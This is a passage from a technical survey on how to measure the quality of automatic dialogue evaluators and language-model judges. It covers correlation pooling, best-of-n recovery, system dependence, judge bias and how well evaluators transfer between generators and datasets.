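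Q orders each generator's replies perfectly, so its within-generator correlation is 1. But it scores A's replies far too high, which lowers its pooled correlation to −0.67. Q suits a developer choosing among several replies from B, while P suits one deciding whether B is better than A.

The pooled correlation combines the two abilities. Let $b_h$ and $b_s$ be the shares of the variance in human and evaluator scores that come from differences between the generators' averages. Then

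$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{b_h b_s}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_h)(1-b_s)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the generators' average scores and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each generator's average from its scores. In the example, 83 percent of the variance is between generators, so the result for P is $0.83 \times 1 + 0.17 \times 0 = 0.83$. The more the generators in a test differ in quality, the less the pooled correlation depends on ranking the replies of any one of them.

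A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers grouped the replies. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the yearly machine translation workshop WMT traditionally calculated a correlation across the translations of each sentence and averaged the results. It pooled all translations in 2021, then reported both of these correlations and within-system correlations in 2022. ADEM's rank correlation of about 0.41 with human scores was calculated on pooled replies from four sources, so part of it may come from differences between the sources.

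Averaging errors over many outputs can make a metric much more reliable for ranking whole systems than for scoring single sentences. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies…* (2019) reports that the correlation between BLEU, a word-overlap score, and human scores is above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single sentences.

### Choosing among replies to one context

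Within-generator correlation removes differences between generators but not differences between contexts. Some contexts are easy to answer, and an evaluator that detects them will give high scores where people do. Detecting easy contexts is useful for deciding which replies to hold back from users, but not for best-of-n selection, where all the candidates answer the same context.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's scores for four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts with the dataset's reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted. Differences between prompts made up 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 percent in GPT-5's. By the formula above, with prompts in place of generators, agreement about responses to the same prompt contributed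 only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

To express what this means for selection, Landesberg uses *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the evaluator achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of chosen reply} - \text{quality of random reply}}{\text{quality of best reply} - \text{quality of random reply}}$$

with each quality averaged over prompts. The judge's recovery was 21 percent. It chose the best of the four responses 31.6 percent of the time, when guessing would achieve about 25 percent. Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied and chance often decided the choice.

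In a small follow-up, all four candidates came from one generator, so the overall correlation was a within-generator correlation. It was 0.70, yet recovery was only 2.2 percent. The exact figures aren't reliable, because there were only 24 prompts and the reference scores came from a stronger language model. But the result shows that even a high within-generator correlation can't establish that an evaluator is good at selection.

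Pairwise accuracy within each context is better, though it weights every pair equally. Landesberg gives an example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. An evaluator that swaps only the top two orders five of the six pairs correctly but chooses the 0.70 reply, which is worse than the 0.74 expected from a random choice. Another evaluator could reverse the bottom three, get only half the pairs right, and still choose the best reply. Recovery distinguishes these cases, but it requires human scores for every candidate.

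Correlations within a context can also mislead. If an evaluator gives all the candidates the same score, the correlation is undefined, and software usually leaves that context out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that rounding an evaluator's scores into a few bins could greatly raise its average correlation, because difficult groups were then excluded. Developers should therefore report how many contexts they excluded, or use pairwise accuracy, which is always defined.

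### Replies of similar quality

Mixing good and bad generators inflates a correlation, and testing only replies of similar quality deflates it. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. Suppose an evaluator's score equals the human score plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and the human scores have standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

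The correlation is 0.82 when $\sigma_e = 1$ and $\sigma_h = 1.42$, the spread in Zhao and colleagues' data. If a new generator's replies are more alike and $\sigma_h$ is only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the evaluator's errors are the same size.

The lower figure is correct for the new replies, and the evaluator will make more mistakes ranking them. The transfer gap takes this drop into account, but a developer who has only the old evaluator should at least report the standard deviation of the human scores next to each correlation.

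Reporting the average size of the errors instead doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the evaluator's typical error stays at one point, but an evaluator that gave every reply the average human score would have a typical error of only 0.5 on the new replies, even though it could not rank them.

Landesberg shows how much the choice of test responses can affect a judge's measured performance. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the judge's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21 to 67 percent. Excluding ties, the judge correctly ordered 98 percent of the pairs containing an unhelpful response, but its accuracy on pairs of ordinary responses was still 68 percent.

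Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) built the largest collection of dialogue generators for *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*. They trained 1,750 chatbots with different settings, used eight decoding strategies, and scored the replies with many automatic measures. The measures agreed much better across all the chatbots than across the top ones alone. On one test set, 48 percent of the systems were in the top tenth on at least one measure, compared with the 10 percent expected if the measures agreed perfectly.

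These results show how well the measures agree with each other, but not how well any of them agrees with people, because Khayrallah and colleagues collected no human ratings. They instead cite studies of machine translation and text simplification, where correlations with human scores also fell when only the better systems remained.

Their way of choosing top systems probably exaggerates the drop as well. They counted a system as a top one if any measure placed it in the highest 1 percent. This favors systems on which the measures disagree, because a system that scores very high on only one measure is included, while one that scores fairly high on all of them is left out. Choosing the top systems by human ratings would avoid the problem.

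### System dependence

Evaluator Q in the invented example ranked each generator's replies perfectly but put the generators in the wrong order. This happens when the same evaluator score corresponds to different human scores for different generators. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, call this system dependence and measure it in machine translation as follows.

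They start with translations (the replies in this setting) that have both an evaluator score $m$ and a human score. For each system $k$, they fit a curve $f_k(m)$ that predicts the average human score of that system's translations with evaluator score $m$. The fitting method, isotonic regression, finds the closest-fitting curve that never falls as $m$ rises. They then fit a global curve $f_G(m)$ the same way to all systems' translations together.

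If the evaluator treated every system alike, all these curves would coincide. To see how far a system departs from this, they predict its average human score from the global curve and subtract the average from its own curve. This is the *expected deviation*:

$$ED(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_G\big(m_k^{(j)}\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k\big(m_k^{(j)}\big)$$

The second term is essentially the system's average human score, so a positive deviation means the evaluator overrates the system. Two systems are most likely to swap ranks if the evaluator overrates one and underrates the other. The final measure is therefore the range of expected deviations, the largest minus the smallest.

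They applied this to XCOMET, the evaluator that agreed most with human raters in the 2023 WMT comparison, and to 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems. The raters subtract points for errors, so a perfect score is 0. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system people ranked first, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, the system they ranked last.

| System | Human average | Predicted from global curve | Expected deviation | Rank by people | Rank by XCOMET |
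|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.100 | −2.920 | −0.820 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.305 | −2.800 | −0.494 | 2 | 1 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.785 | −3.812 | −0.027 | 6 | 8 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.574 | −4.578 | +1.996 | 15 | 12 |

The range is 1.996 + 0.820 = 2.816 points. NLLB-Greedy rises from 15th to 12th. ONLINE-A drops two places even though its deviation is almost zero, because XCOMET overrates the systems that pass it.

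An evaluator that gives every translation the same score would have a range of 4.474 points, the full difference between the best and worst human averages. XCOMET's range of 2.816 is 63 percent of that. To estimate how large a range chance alone could produce, von Däniken and colleagues repeatedly split one system's ratings into random halves and treated the halves as separate systems. The largest range this produced for XCOMET was 0.68. For English to German, with only 460 rated segments per system, XCOMET's range was 2.83 and the largest range from random halves was 2.44, so chance could explain much more of that result.

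Even a range well above chance doesn't prove unfair treatment, because ordinary noise can also separate the curves. If an evaluator makes random errors of the same size on every system, a translation from a strong system that scores only 0.7 is probably better than its score suggests. The same score from a weak system is less likely to be an underestimate, so the expected human scores differ even though the evaluator has no bias. This noise makes strong systems look underrated and weak ones overrated, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Splitting one system's ratings can't detect the effect, because both halves have the same quality.

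But unbiased noise shouldn't change the order of the systems' averages once there are enough translations. With nearly 2,000 translations from each system, XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy above ONLINE-M, even though people rated ONLINE-M 1.14 points higher. This reversal is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the range of 2.816.

A developer who has labels for two dialogue generators can draw the same curves for both. If an evaluator score of 4 corresponds to a human rating of 4.1 for greedy replies and 3.3 for sampled ones, the developer shouldn't use the evaluator to choose between a greedy and a sampled reply without correcting the scores.

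### Unequal treatment by language-model judges

Judges are also biased for or against particular chatbots. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges score the responses of 63 chatbots to 500 instructions. They defined a judge's bias toward a chatbot as the average difference between the chatbot's win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to people, across all opponents. Many judges also exaggerated real differences, giving a win rate above 90 percent where people gave 80. This makes strong chatbots look better and weak ones look worse without changing their order, so the researchers corrected for it before measuring bias.

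Most judges shared some biases. Many ranked Athene-70B first, and the judges' median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38, whereas people ranked it 27th. Judges whose bias varied more from chatbot to chatbot tended to rank the chatbots less accurately (correlation −0.56). The judges that were best at assessing individual responses, as measured on a benchmark of response pairs, were not always the best at ranking chatbots.

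An evaluator's accuracy doesn't determine whether its win rates are correct. Suppose an evaluator disagrees with people on 30 of 100 comparisons between two chatbots, so its accuracy is 70 percent. If 15 of these errors favour each chatbot, they cancel and the win rate is correct. If 25 favour the same chatbot, its win rate is 20 points too high. *Favi-Score* (2024) proposes a measure based on this imbalance, calculated only from the comparisons where people and the evaluator disagree.

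Newer judges have the same problem. Of the five tested by Han and Kim, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated chatbots from their own company more favourably than human voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them less favourably. Human voters ranked the chatbot Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, but the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges put three different models first on one benchmark. Qwen, as a judge, ranked itself joint first, although the judges' combined ranking put it last. But on another benchmark, four of the five judges produced the same order.

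*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judges' rank correlations with human panels were mostly 0.35 or less, and it recommends combining judges from different companies. This helps if their biases differ, but a majority vote can't remove a bias that every judge shares. All five of Han and Kim's judges scored chatbots from Mistral and Alibaba lower than people did. The majority vote ranked the chatbots less accurately than either of the two best judges alone.

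### The number of generators

With only two generators, the correlation between the evaluator's average scores and the average human scores is always 1 or −1. Three generators have only six possible orders, and four have 24. Two of the datasets in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) have two generators, and two have four.

One of the datasets with four generators shows how unstable such results are. The evaluator BERT-RUBER had a Pearson correlation of 0.958 with human ratings but a Spearman correlation of only 0.200. This can happen when one generator is much better or worse than the other three, and the evaluator gets that large difference right but the small ones wrong. Six of the 23 evaluators put all four generators in the right order. On a different dataset with 11 generators, the same six had Spearman correlations from 0.10 to 0.67.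 Some of the perfect rankings may have been luck. If 23 evaluators guessed independently, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one ordered four generators correctly.

A standard approximation gives the uncertainty for an observed Pearson correlation of 0.7:

| Generators | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.54 to 0.81 |

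Rating more replies from the same four generators would make their averages more precise but would not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having so few generators. Closely related generators also provide less information than independent ones, so 18 generators built from six response models do not count as 18 independent cases.

Han and Kim could not tell bias from chance using the ranking alone, because it covered only nine chatbots. They simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones but made their errors at random. Every real judge's rank correlation, even that of GPT-6 Luna, the least accurate, was within the range these simulations produced. The biases became clear only when they compared the judges' scores with the human votes for each company's chatbots.

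*Soft pairwise accuracy* also gets more information from a few generators, by considering how clear the difference between each pair is. It compares the pair's p-value under human scores with its p-value under the evaluator's scores, and gives more credit the closer they are. An evaluator therefore loses little for reversing two generators that people could barely separate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that WMT used it as an official measure in 2024 and 2025. The measure still can't show how an evaluator would treat generators outside the test.

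### Measures for each use

For a selector that will send replies to users, the most direct measure is the *human win rate* of the replies it chooses. People compare each chosen reply with the one users would otherwise receive, such as a greedy reply or a random candidate, and say which they prefer. This measures the whole system, including how much the candidates differ, and requires only one comparison per context instead of a rating for every candidate. At the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, distinguishing a true win rate of 60 percent from an even split takes about 190 comparisons, not counting ties, and distinguishing 55 percent takes about 780.

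The same method can help a developer decide whether to reuse an evaluator. The old evaluator and one trained on the new generator choose replies from the same candidates, and people compare their choices. Contexts where both choose the same reply need no labels. If the choices differ in 40 percent of contexts and people prefer the new evaluator's choice in 60 percent of those, switching to the new evaluator would give users a better reply in 24 percent of all contexts and a worse one in 16 percent. The developer can weigh that improvement against the price of the labels.

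| Use | Main measure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing generators | Share of generator pairs in the right order, plus the bias toward each generator | Many generators, with human scores for each |
| Holding back poor replies from one generator | Within-generator correlation | One reply to each of many contexts |
| Best-of-n selection from one generator | Pairwise accuracy within each context, and recovery | Several rated replies to each context |
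| Best-of-n selection across decoding schemes | The same, plus the bias toward each scheme | Rated replies from every scheme to each context |
| Checking a deployed selector | Human win rate of the chosen replies | The chosen reply and the alternative for each context |

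## Exchanging evaluators between two ways of generating responses

Sakaeda and Kawahara tested each of their two best-of-seven systems with an evaluator trained on its own replies and then with one trained on a different source. They measured the system's win rate in human evaluation against the same baselines both times, so the difference shows roughly how much of the benefit of selection remains after the exchange.

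### The two systems

Both systems start from a Japanese version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, fine-tuned on 800,000 Twitter messages and their replies. The first system, DE, varies the decoding scheme to produce one candidate reply by greedy search, one by beam search and five by top-50 sampling.

The second system, DA, varies the *dialogue act*, the role a reply plays in a conversation, such as giving advice or asking a question. Sakaeda and Kawahara had crowdworkers label the acts in a set of tweets, trained classifiers on those labels, and used them to label about 270,000 more replies. They then fine-tuned DE's response model further on these replies, pairing each with an instruction that named its act. They also included the same number of replies paired with only a general instruction to respond. DA's candidates are one general reply and one for each of six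 acts. The act labels are only approximate, since the classifiers were right about 70 percent of the time in a manual check.

The test used 2,000 Twitter messages that were not in the training data. Three crowdworkers compared the chosen reply with a baseline reply and said which system they would rather keep talking to, and the majority decided. The baselines were a random candidate and the system's default reply (greedy for DE, general for DA).

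### Results

The *net win* is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses among $N$ independent comparisons, its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{N}}$$

With $N = 2{,}000$ for every comparison, this gives:

| Comparison | Matching evaluator (win–lose–even) | Net win | Exchanged evaluator (win–lose–even) | Net win | Loss from exchange |
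|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE against greedy | 44–21–35 | 23 ± 1.7 | 47–24–28 | 23 ± 1.8 | 0 ± 2.5 |
| DE against random | 50–24–26 | 26 ± 1.8 | 47–27–26 | 20 ± 1.9 | 6 ± 2.6 |
| DA against general | 42–25–33 | 17 ± 1.8 | 36–25–40 | 11 ± 1.7 | 6 ± 2.5 |
| DA against random | 44–21–35 | 23 ± 1.7 | 45–25–30 | 20 ± 1.8 | 3 ± 2.5 |

Selection clearly still helps after the exchange. Even the smallest net win, 11 points, is more than six standard errors above zero.

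The evidence for a loss is weaker. Two of the four comparisons show a loss of six points, at 2.3 and 2.4 standard errors, but a strict test across four comparisons would require about 2.5. The published percentages are also rounded to whole numbers, so a six-point loss could be anywhere from four to eight points. On average, the net win falls from 22.25 to 18.5 points, or by about a sixth.

These standard errors may be too large, because both evaluators chose replies to the same messages and probably often chose the same reply. But they also leave out random variation in training, and Sakaeda and Kawahara report only one result for each evaluator.

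The exchanged evaluator had the same net win against greedy search as the matching evaluator, but its wins and losses each rose by 3 percentage points. The greedy reply is itself one of DE's candidates, so whenever the evaluator picks it, people compare two identical replies. The matching evaluator picked it 12 percent of the time, which could account for a third of its ties. The exchanged evaluator may have tied less often because it picked the greedy reply less often.

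DA shows the opposite pattern against its general reply. Wins fell from 42 to 36 percent and ties rose from 33 to 40, but losses stayed at 25. Perhaps the exchanged evaluator, which was trained on replies with no specified act, chose the general reply more often and so missed chances to improve on it. Sakaeda and Kawahara report the chosen candidates only for the matching evaluators, so it's hard to tell whether this happened.

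A small loss is also less impressive if the matching evaluator was not very good. In one example, a user remarks that a battery runs out quickly. DA's own evaluator gave 3.4 to a reply that only repeated this and 3.3 to the reply Sakaeda and Kawahara thought was best, which advised replacing the battery.

### Reusing the DA evaluator for 49 candidates

The same paper also reused the DA evaluator in a third system, DADE, which applied DE's seven decoding schemes to each of DA's seven instructions. The evaluator chose among the resulting 49 candidates. People preferred its choices to a random one of the 49 by 73 percent to 14, and to the choices of the seven-candidate DA system by 45 percent to 32. The DA evaluator was therefore still useful with a wider range of decoding schemes.

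But DADE's chosen replies were no better than DE's greedy replies (44 to 43), and they lost to DE's chosen replies by 38 to 51. Their large win over random candidates must be partly due to how bad those candidates were. Sakaeda and Kawahara blame the automatically labelled training data, which was badly skewed, with about 90,000 replies about plans and only 2,284 giving advice. They did not train an evaluator on DADE's own replies, so the transfer gap for this system is unknown.

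### How different were the two evaluators?

The paper describes the exchange in a few lines and doesn't specify which evaluator scored which candidates. Presumably, DE used DA's evaluator and DA used DE's. If so, the exchange was mild, because DA's response model was DE's with further fine-tuning and the messages came from the same collection of tweets.

The evaluators also appear to have shared half of their 8,000 training replies, because the dataset contains only one set of 4,000 human-written replies rated for engagingness. If so, the exchange replaced only the generated half. The evaluators could in principle have learned most of what they needed from the human-written half, in which case the result is little evidence about transfer from one generator to another.

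Other research makes it doubtful that human-written replies would be enough. *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Hu, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) tested a BERT selector on a chatbot for tasks such as booking restaurants. The selector first learned to tell the true next reply in a human conversation from replies taken from elsewhere. It found the true reply among random ones 77 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. But when it chose among 20 samples from the chatbot, its choices scored 17.1 BLEU, better than a random sample (15.8) but worse than greedy search (18.0). Further training on the chatbot's samples, labelled by their similarity to the reference response, raised this to 19.1.

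BLEU is a poor measure of dialogue quality, and in a small human test, one of Hu and colleagues' selectors did no better than greedy search despite scoring higher on BLEU. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that random replies are mostly off-topic, whereas a chatbot's samples are mostly on-topic and differ in subtler ways.

Two other studies found similar problems. In *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (2017), a ranker trained on film scripts, tweets and chat logs learned only to rank replies resembling those sources higher. In *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2024), evaluators trained on real conversations matched people's judgments well for human replies but less well for chatbots' replies.

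None of these evaluators was trained on ratings, though. Five people scored each of Sakaeda and Kawahara's human-written replies, so an evaluator could learn from those scores what makes one relevant reply more engaging than another. An evaluator trained on only those 4,000 replies would have been a useful control and required no new labels.

Sakaeda and Kawahara also did not report either evaluator's correlation with human scores, and they did not have people compare the two evaluators' choices directly, so readers have to infer the transfer gap from how well each evaluator did against a common baseline.

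### Why choosing a reply is easier than ranking two generators

Even if this result holds for other systems, it applies to choosing among one system's candidates. Ranking two generators is harder because of the system dependence that von Däniken and colleagues measured. If an evaluator overrates all of one generator's replies by the same amount, the error cancels when the evaluator compares two of those replies, but not when it compares that generator with another. For example, if people rate generator B 0.2 points above generator A, but the evaluator overrates A by 0.3 points relative to B, the evaluator will rank A first however many replies it scores.

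*On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) also found, in preliminary experiments, that an evaluator's error rates differ between generators, so they must be estimated for each one. In Han and Kim's study, even Claude Opus 5.5, the judge least affected by response order, did not reliably reproduce a clear human preference on eight of 23 pairs of chatbots.

Selection is also more forgiving because an evaluator doesn't have to find the best reply to be useful. If human and evaluator scores within a context follow a joint normal distribution, the expected improvement over a random candidate is

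$$\text{gain} = r \, \sigma \, E_n$$

where $r$ is the correlation within a context, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' human scores, and $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal values (about 1.35 for seven candidates). A perfect evaluator has $r = 1$, so an evaluator's recovery is simply $r$.

Real judges come fairly close to this. Landesberg had five judges choose among four responses to each of about 500 prompts:

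| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |

By this rule, an evaluator whose correlation drops from 0.42 to 0.35 on a new generator loses a sixth of its benefit. If net wins are roughly proportional to the gain in quality, the average loss in Sakaeda and Kawahara's experiment was about the same.

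However, selection helps little if the candidates are nearly the same. On a second dataset, Hu and colleagues' chatbot produced an average of only 10.4 different replies in 20 attempts, and selection improved BLEU by just 0.5 points over beam search. Also, because DE's candidates come from three decoding schemes, an evaluator's bias toward one scheme would not cancel out in comparisons between candidates.

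### Later best-of-n experiments with dialogue

Later studies of best-of-n selection in dialogue have not repeated the exchange, but *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation* (Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker, 2023) compares an evaluator trained for one system with evaluators trained on other data. The system is Athena, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa that chooses among replies from many generators. An evaluator trained on Athena's own labelled candidates picked a reply that the annotators approved of in 63 of 89 test cases (71 percent). The best off-the-shelf evaluator, trained on Reddit threads, did so in 42 (47 percent), and a hand-written rule based mostly on staying on topic did so in 50 (56 percent).

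This 24-point gap is much larger than any in Sakaeda and Kawahara's results, but the change of generator is not its only cause. The Reddit evaluator was trained for a different task, predicting how long a discussion a comment would start. Athena's evaluator also received the current topic and the generator of each reply as inputs, so it could learn to correct for differences between generators. The comparison is a reason for caution about using a ready-made evaluator from a distant source, but it is weaker evidence about one trained on a similar chatbot with the same rating question.

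Two other studies trained selectors on logs of real conversations instead of ratings. One of them, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), used selectors to choose among 20 replies sampled from the chatbot BlenderBot. A selector trained to predict whether the user's next message would have at least 20 words had a net win of 12 points over the usual reply. Another, trained to predict whether the user would answer at all, had a net win of −1 point and raised the share of controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 percent.

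In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a similar label, whether the user continued, and found that selecting responses made live conversations about 50 percent longer. The two results don't contradict each other, because the chatbots and the amounts of data differed, but they show that a selector can look successful on one measure and useless on another. Neither study tried an evaluator from a different chatbot.

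The clearest recent test of a selector on candidates from other models is in mathematics and programming. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a selector on answers from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then had it choose among eight answers from that model and from two larger ones. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, its recovery was 74 percent for the original model, 54 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 52 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. On HMMT 2025, another set, recovery rose with model size, from 40 to 75 and 97 percent. These figures show that the selector remained useful on the larger models' answers, though each score rests on only about 30 problems. Toshniwal and colleagues did not train a selector on those answers, so the figures don't show how much a matching one would have added.

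## Unseen response models and new conversation datasets

Sakaeda and Kawahara exchanged evaluators between two closely related systems that answered the same kind of tweets. Studies from 2017 to 2021 tested larger changes, such as replies from a source missing from the training labels or a different collection of conversations. Their chatbots were tiny by current standards, so the exact correlations are now only of historical interest. But the mistakes that are easy to make when interpreting these studies still matter to anyone who runs such a test today.

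### ADEM without one of its four sources

Lowe and colleagues collected replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations from four sources. TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder are retrieval models, which pick an existing human-written reply instead of composing one. HRED is a neural network that generates its replies word by word. Crowdworkers wrote the rest. Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM four times, each time without one source, and calculated its Pearson correlation with human ratings over the whole test set and over the missing source alone. The intervals below assume 154 replies per source, a quarter of the test set:

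| Source left out of training | Whole test set | Left-out source only | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.409 | 0.196 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.373 | 0.027 | −0.13 to 0.18 |
| HRED | 0.396 | 0.148 | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.298 | 0.148 | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Average | 0.369 | 0.130 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Random quarter of the labels | 0.384 | not reported | |

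Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM could generalize to every source except the Dual Encoder, and noted that leaving out a source lowered the correlation only slightly more than leaving out the same number of labels at random (0.369 against 0.384). But three quarters of the replies in that comparison came from sources that ADEM had trained on. The correlations are also pooled across sources, so scoring crowdworkers' replies above the Dual Encoder's raises them even if ADEM can't rank the replies within either source.

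The results for the left-out sources are the real test, and they are weak. The average of 0.130 is about three standard errors above zero, so ADEM did retain some skill. Lowe and colleagues found the result for HRED particularly surprising, because ADEM had then trained only on human-written text, but its p-value was 0.07. The data don't show that the Dual Encoder was a special case either, since the difference between 0.196 and 0.027 is only about 1.5 standard errors. (The crowdworkers' figure may be a copying error, as it repeats HRED's down to the p-value. The rank correlations differ, at 0.151 for HRED and 0.216 for crowdworkers.)

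Leaving out the crowdworkers' replies worsened ADEM's result on the whole test set the most. People rated these replies highest, so without them ADEM probably had few good replies to learn from.

Whether 0.130 is a loss at all depends on ADEM's correlation within each source after training on all four, which even the paper's supplement does not report. The pooled figure leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose differences between the sources' averages make up a share $b$ of the variance in both the human and the ADEM scores. Across the four sources, the fully trained ADEM's average scores had a correlation of 0.954 with the average human ratings. If the control was similar in this respect, then

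$$0.384 \approx 0.954\,b + (1-b)\,r_{\text{within}}$$

If $b$ is 10 percent, the within-source correlation is 0.32, and leaving out a source lowered it by 0.19. If $b$ is 20 percent, the correlation is 0.24 and the drop is 0.11. At 35 percent, the correlation is only 0.08, and ADEM did slightly better on sources it had not trained on. The experiment therefore shows that ADEM was somewhat better than chance on unseen sources, but not how much worse it was than an ADEM trained on labels from those sources.

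### From DailyDialog to PersonaChat and back

Zhao and colleagues used the same kinds of generator with different conversations. They took 100 conversations from DailyDialog, a human-written collection about everyday life. Each conversation had 20 possible replies (18 generated, one human-written and one random). They used 720 of the 900 rated replies for training, 90 for validation and 90 for testing. They then repeated the procedure with PersonaChat, where two people get to know each other while playing assigned characters.

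They published the results by training set. Grouped by test set, the Pearson correlations show the transfer gap:

| Evaluator | Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | DailyDialog | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa | PersonaChat | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| RUBER | DailyDialog | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| RUBER | PersonaChat | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

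On each test set, the RoBERTa evaluator trained on the same dataset did better than the one trained on the other (0.75 against 0.69 on PersonaChat, and 0.64 against 0.50 on DailyDialog). Both evaluators scored higher on PersonaChat, where the replies were easier to rank. These two effects are a simple explanation for why the evaluator trained on DailyDialog did better on the new dataset while the one trained on PersonaChat did worse. Zhao and colleagues instead concluded from this difference that developers should choose their training data carefully.

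These figures are imprecise because the test set has only 90 replies. The 95 percent interval for 0.64 runs from about 0.50 to 0.75. The gaps between the evaluators are somewhat more certain than this interval suggests, because both evaluators scored the same replies. If their scores had a correlation of 0.7, the gap of 0.14 would be about two standard errors and the gap of 0.06 about one. This is some evidence of a loss on DailyDialog and hardly any of a loss on PersonaChat, and it is far too little to establish that labels transfer better in one direction than in the other.

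The gaps may also be overestimated. The dataset has 900 rated replies to 100 contexts, or about nine per context, and Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether they kept the test contexts out of the training set. If they split the replies at random, an evaluator trained on the same dataset had most of the test contexts in its training data, paired with other replies, an advantage that the evaluator trained on the other dataset lacked.

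The comparison with RUBER, an older evaluator, is much clearer. RUBER adds a score for how similar a reply is to the reference response to a score for how well it fits the context. Its correlations nearly vanished on the other dataset. Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence that their design generalizes better, and it clearly did, but the two evaluators differ in several ways. RoBERTa was pretrained on large amounts of general text, ignores the reference response, and learned from human ratings. RUBER apparently learned from no ratings in this test, because its score of 0.37 on DailyDialog matches the version trained only to recognise true next replies. The version also trained on 720 ratings scored 0.45.

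Training on general text is probably the most important difference. RUBER learned language from some 130,000 examples in a single dataset, so it may have had little exposure to the words and topics of another. If so, the result is encouraging for current evaluators, which all start from large language models. Confirming this would require training RUBER on ratings too, or testing RoBERTa on the other dataset before training it on any ratings.

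Zhao and colleagues also described their evaluator as robust to diverse responses, because it did well on a test set with replies from many generators. But the training set contained replies from the same generators, so the experiment provides no evidence about a new decoding scheme. Their existing labels would be enough to train the evaluator without nucleus-sampled replies and then test it on them. If the 900 ratings cover the generators evenly, there are about 270 nucleus-sampled replies, three times as many as in the whole original test set.

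Another suitable dataset comes from *USR* (2020), which introduced the USR evaluator. It contains one response model's replies to 60 contexts, generated with greedy search and with nucleus sampling at p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, the greedy replies averaged 2.76 and the nucleus-sampled replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.40, depending on p. Using a single response model isolates the effect of the decoding scheme, but 60 replies per scheme are enough to detect only a very large gap.

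### ADEM on other datasets

Lowe and colleagues had left other kinds of conversation to future work. In 2021, Yeh and colleagues tested 23 automatic measures on ten collections of rated replies, using the developers' released models wherever possible. ADEM needs a reference response, which six of the collections include. The table shows Pearson correlations over all the replies in each:

| Dataset | ADEM | Highest of all the measures |
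|---|---|---|
| USR-TopicalChat | −0.060 | 0.412 (USR) |
| USR-PersonaChat | −0.141 | 0.495 (USL-H) |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | −0.060 | 0.566 (GRADE) |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | 0.064 | 0.337 (DEB) |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | −0.036 | 0.356 (DEB) |
| DSTC6 | 0.151 | 0.369 (BERTScore) |

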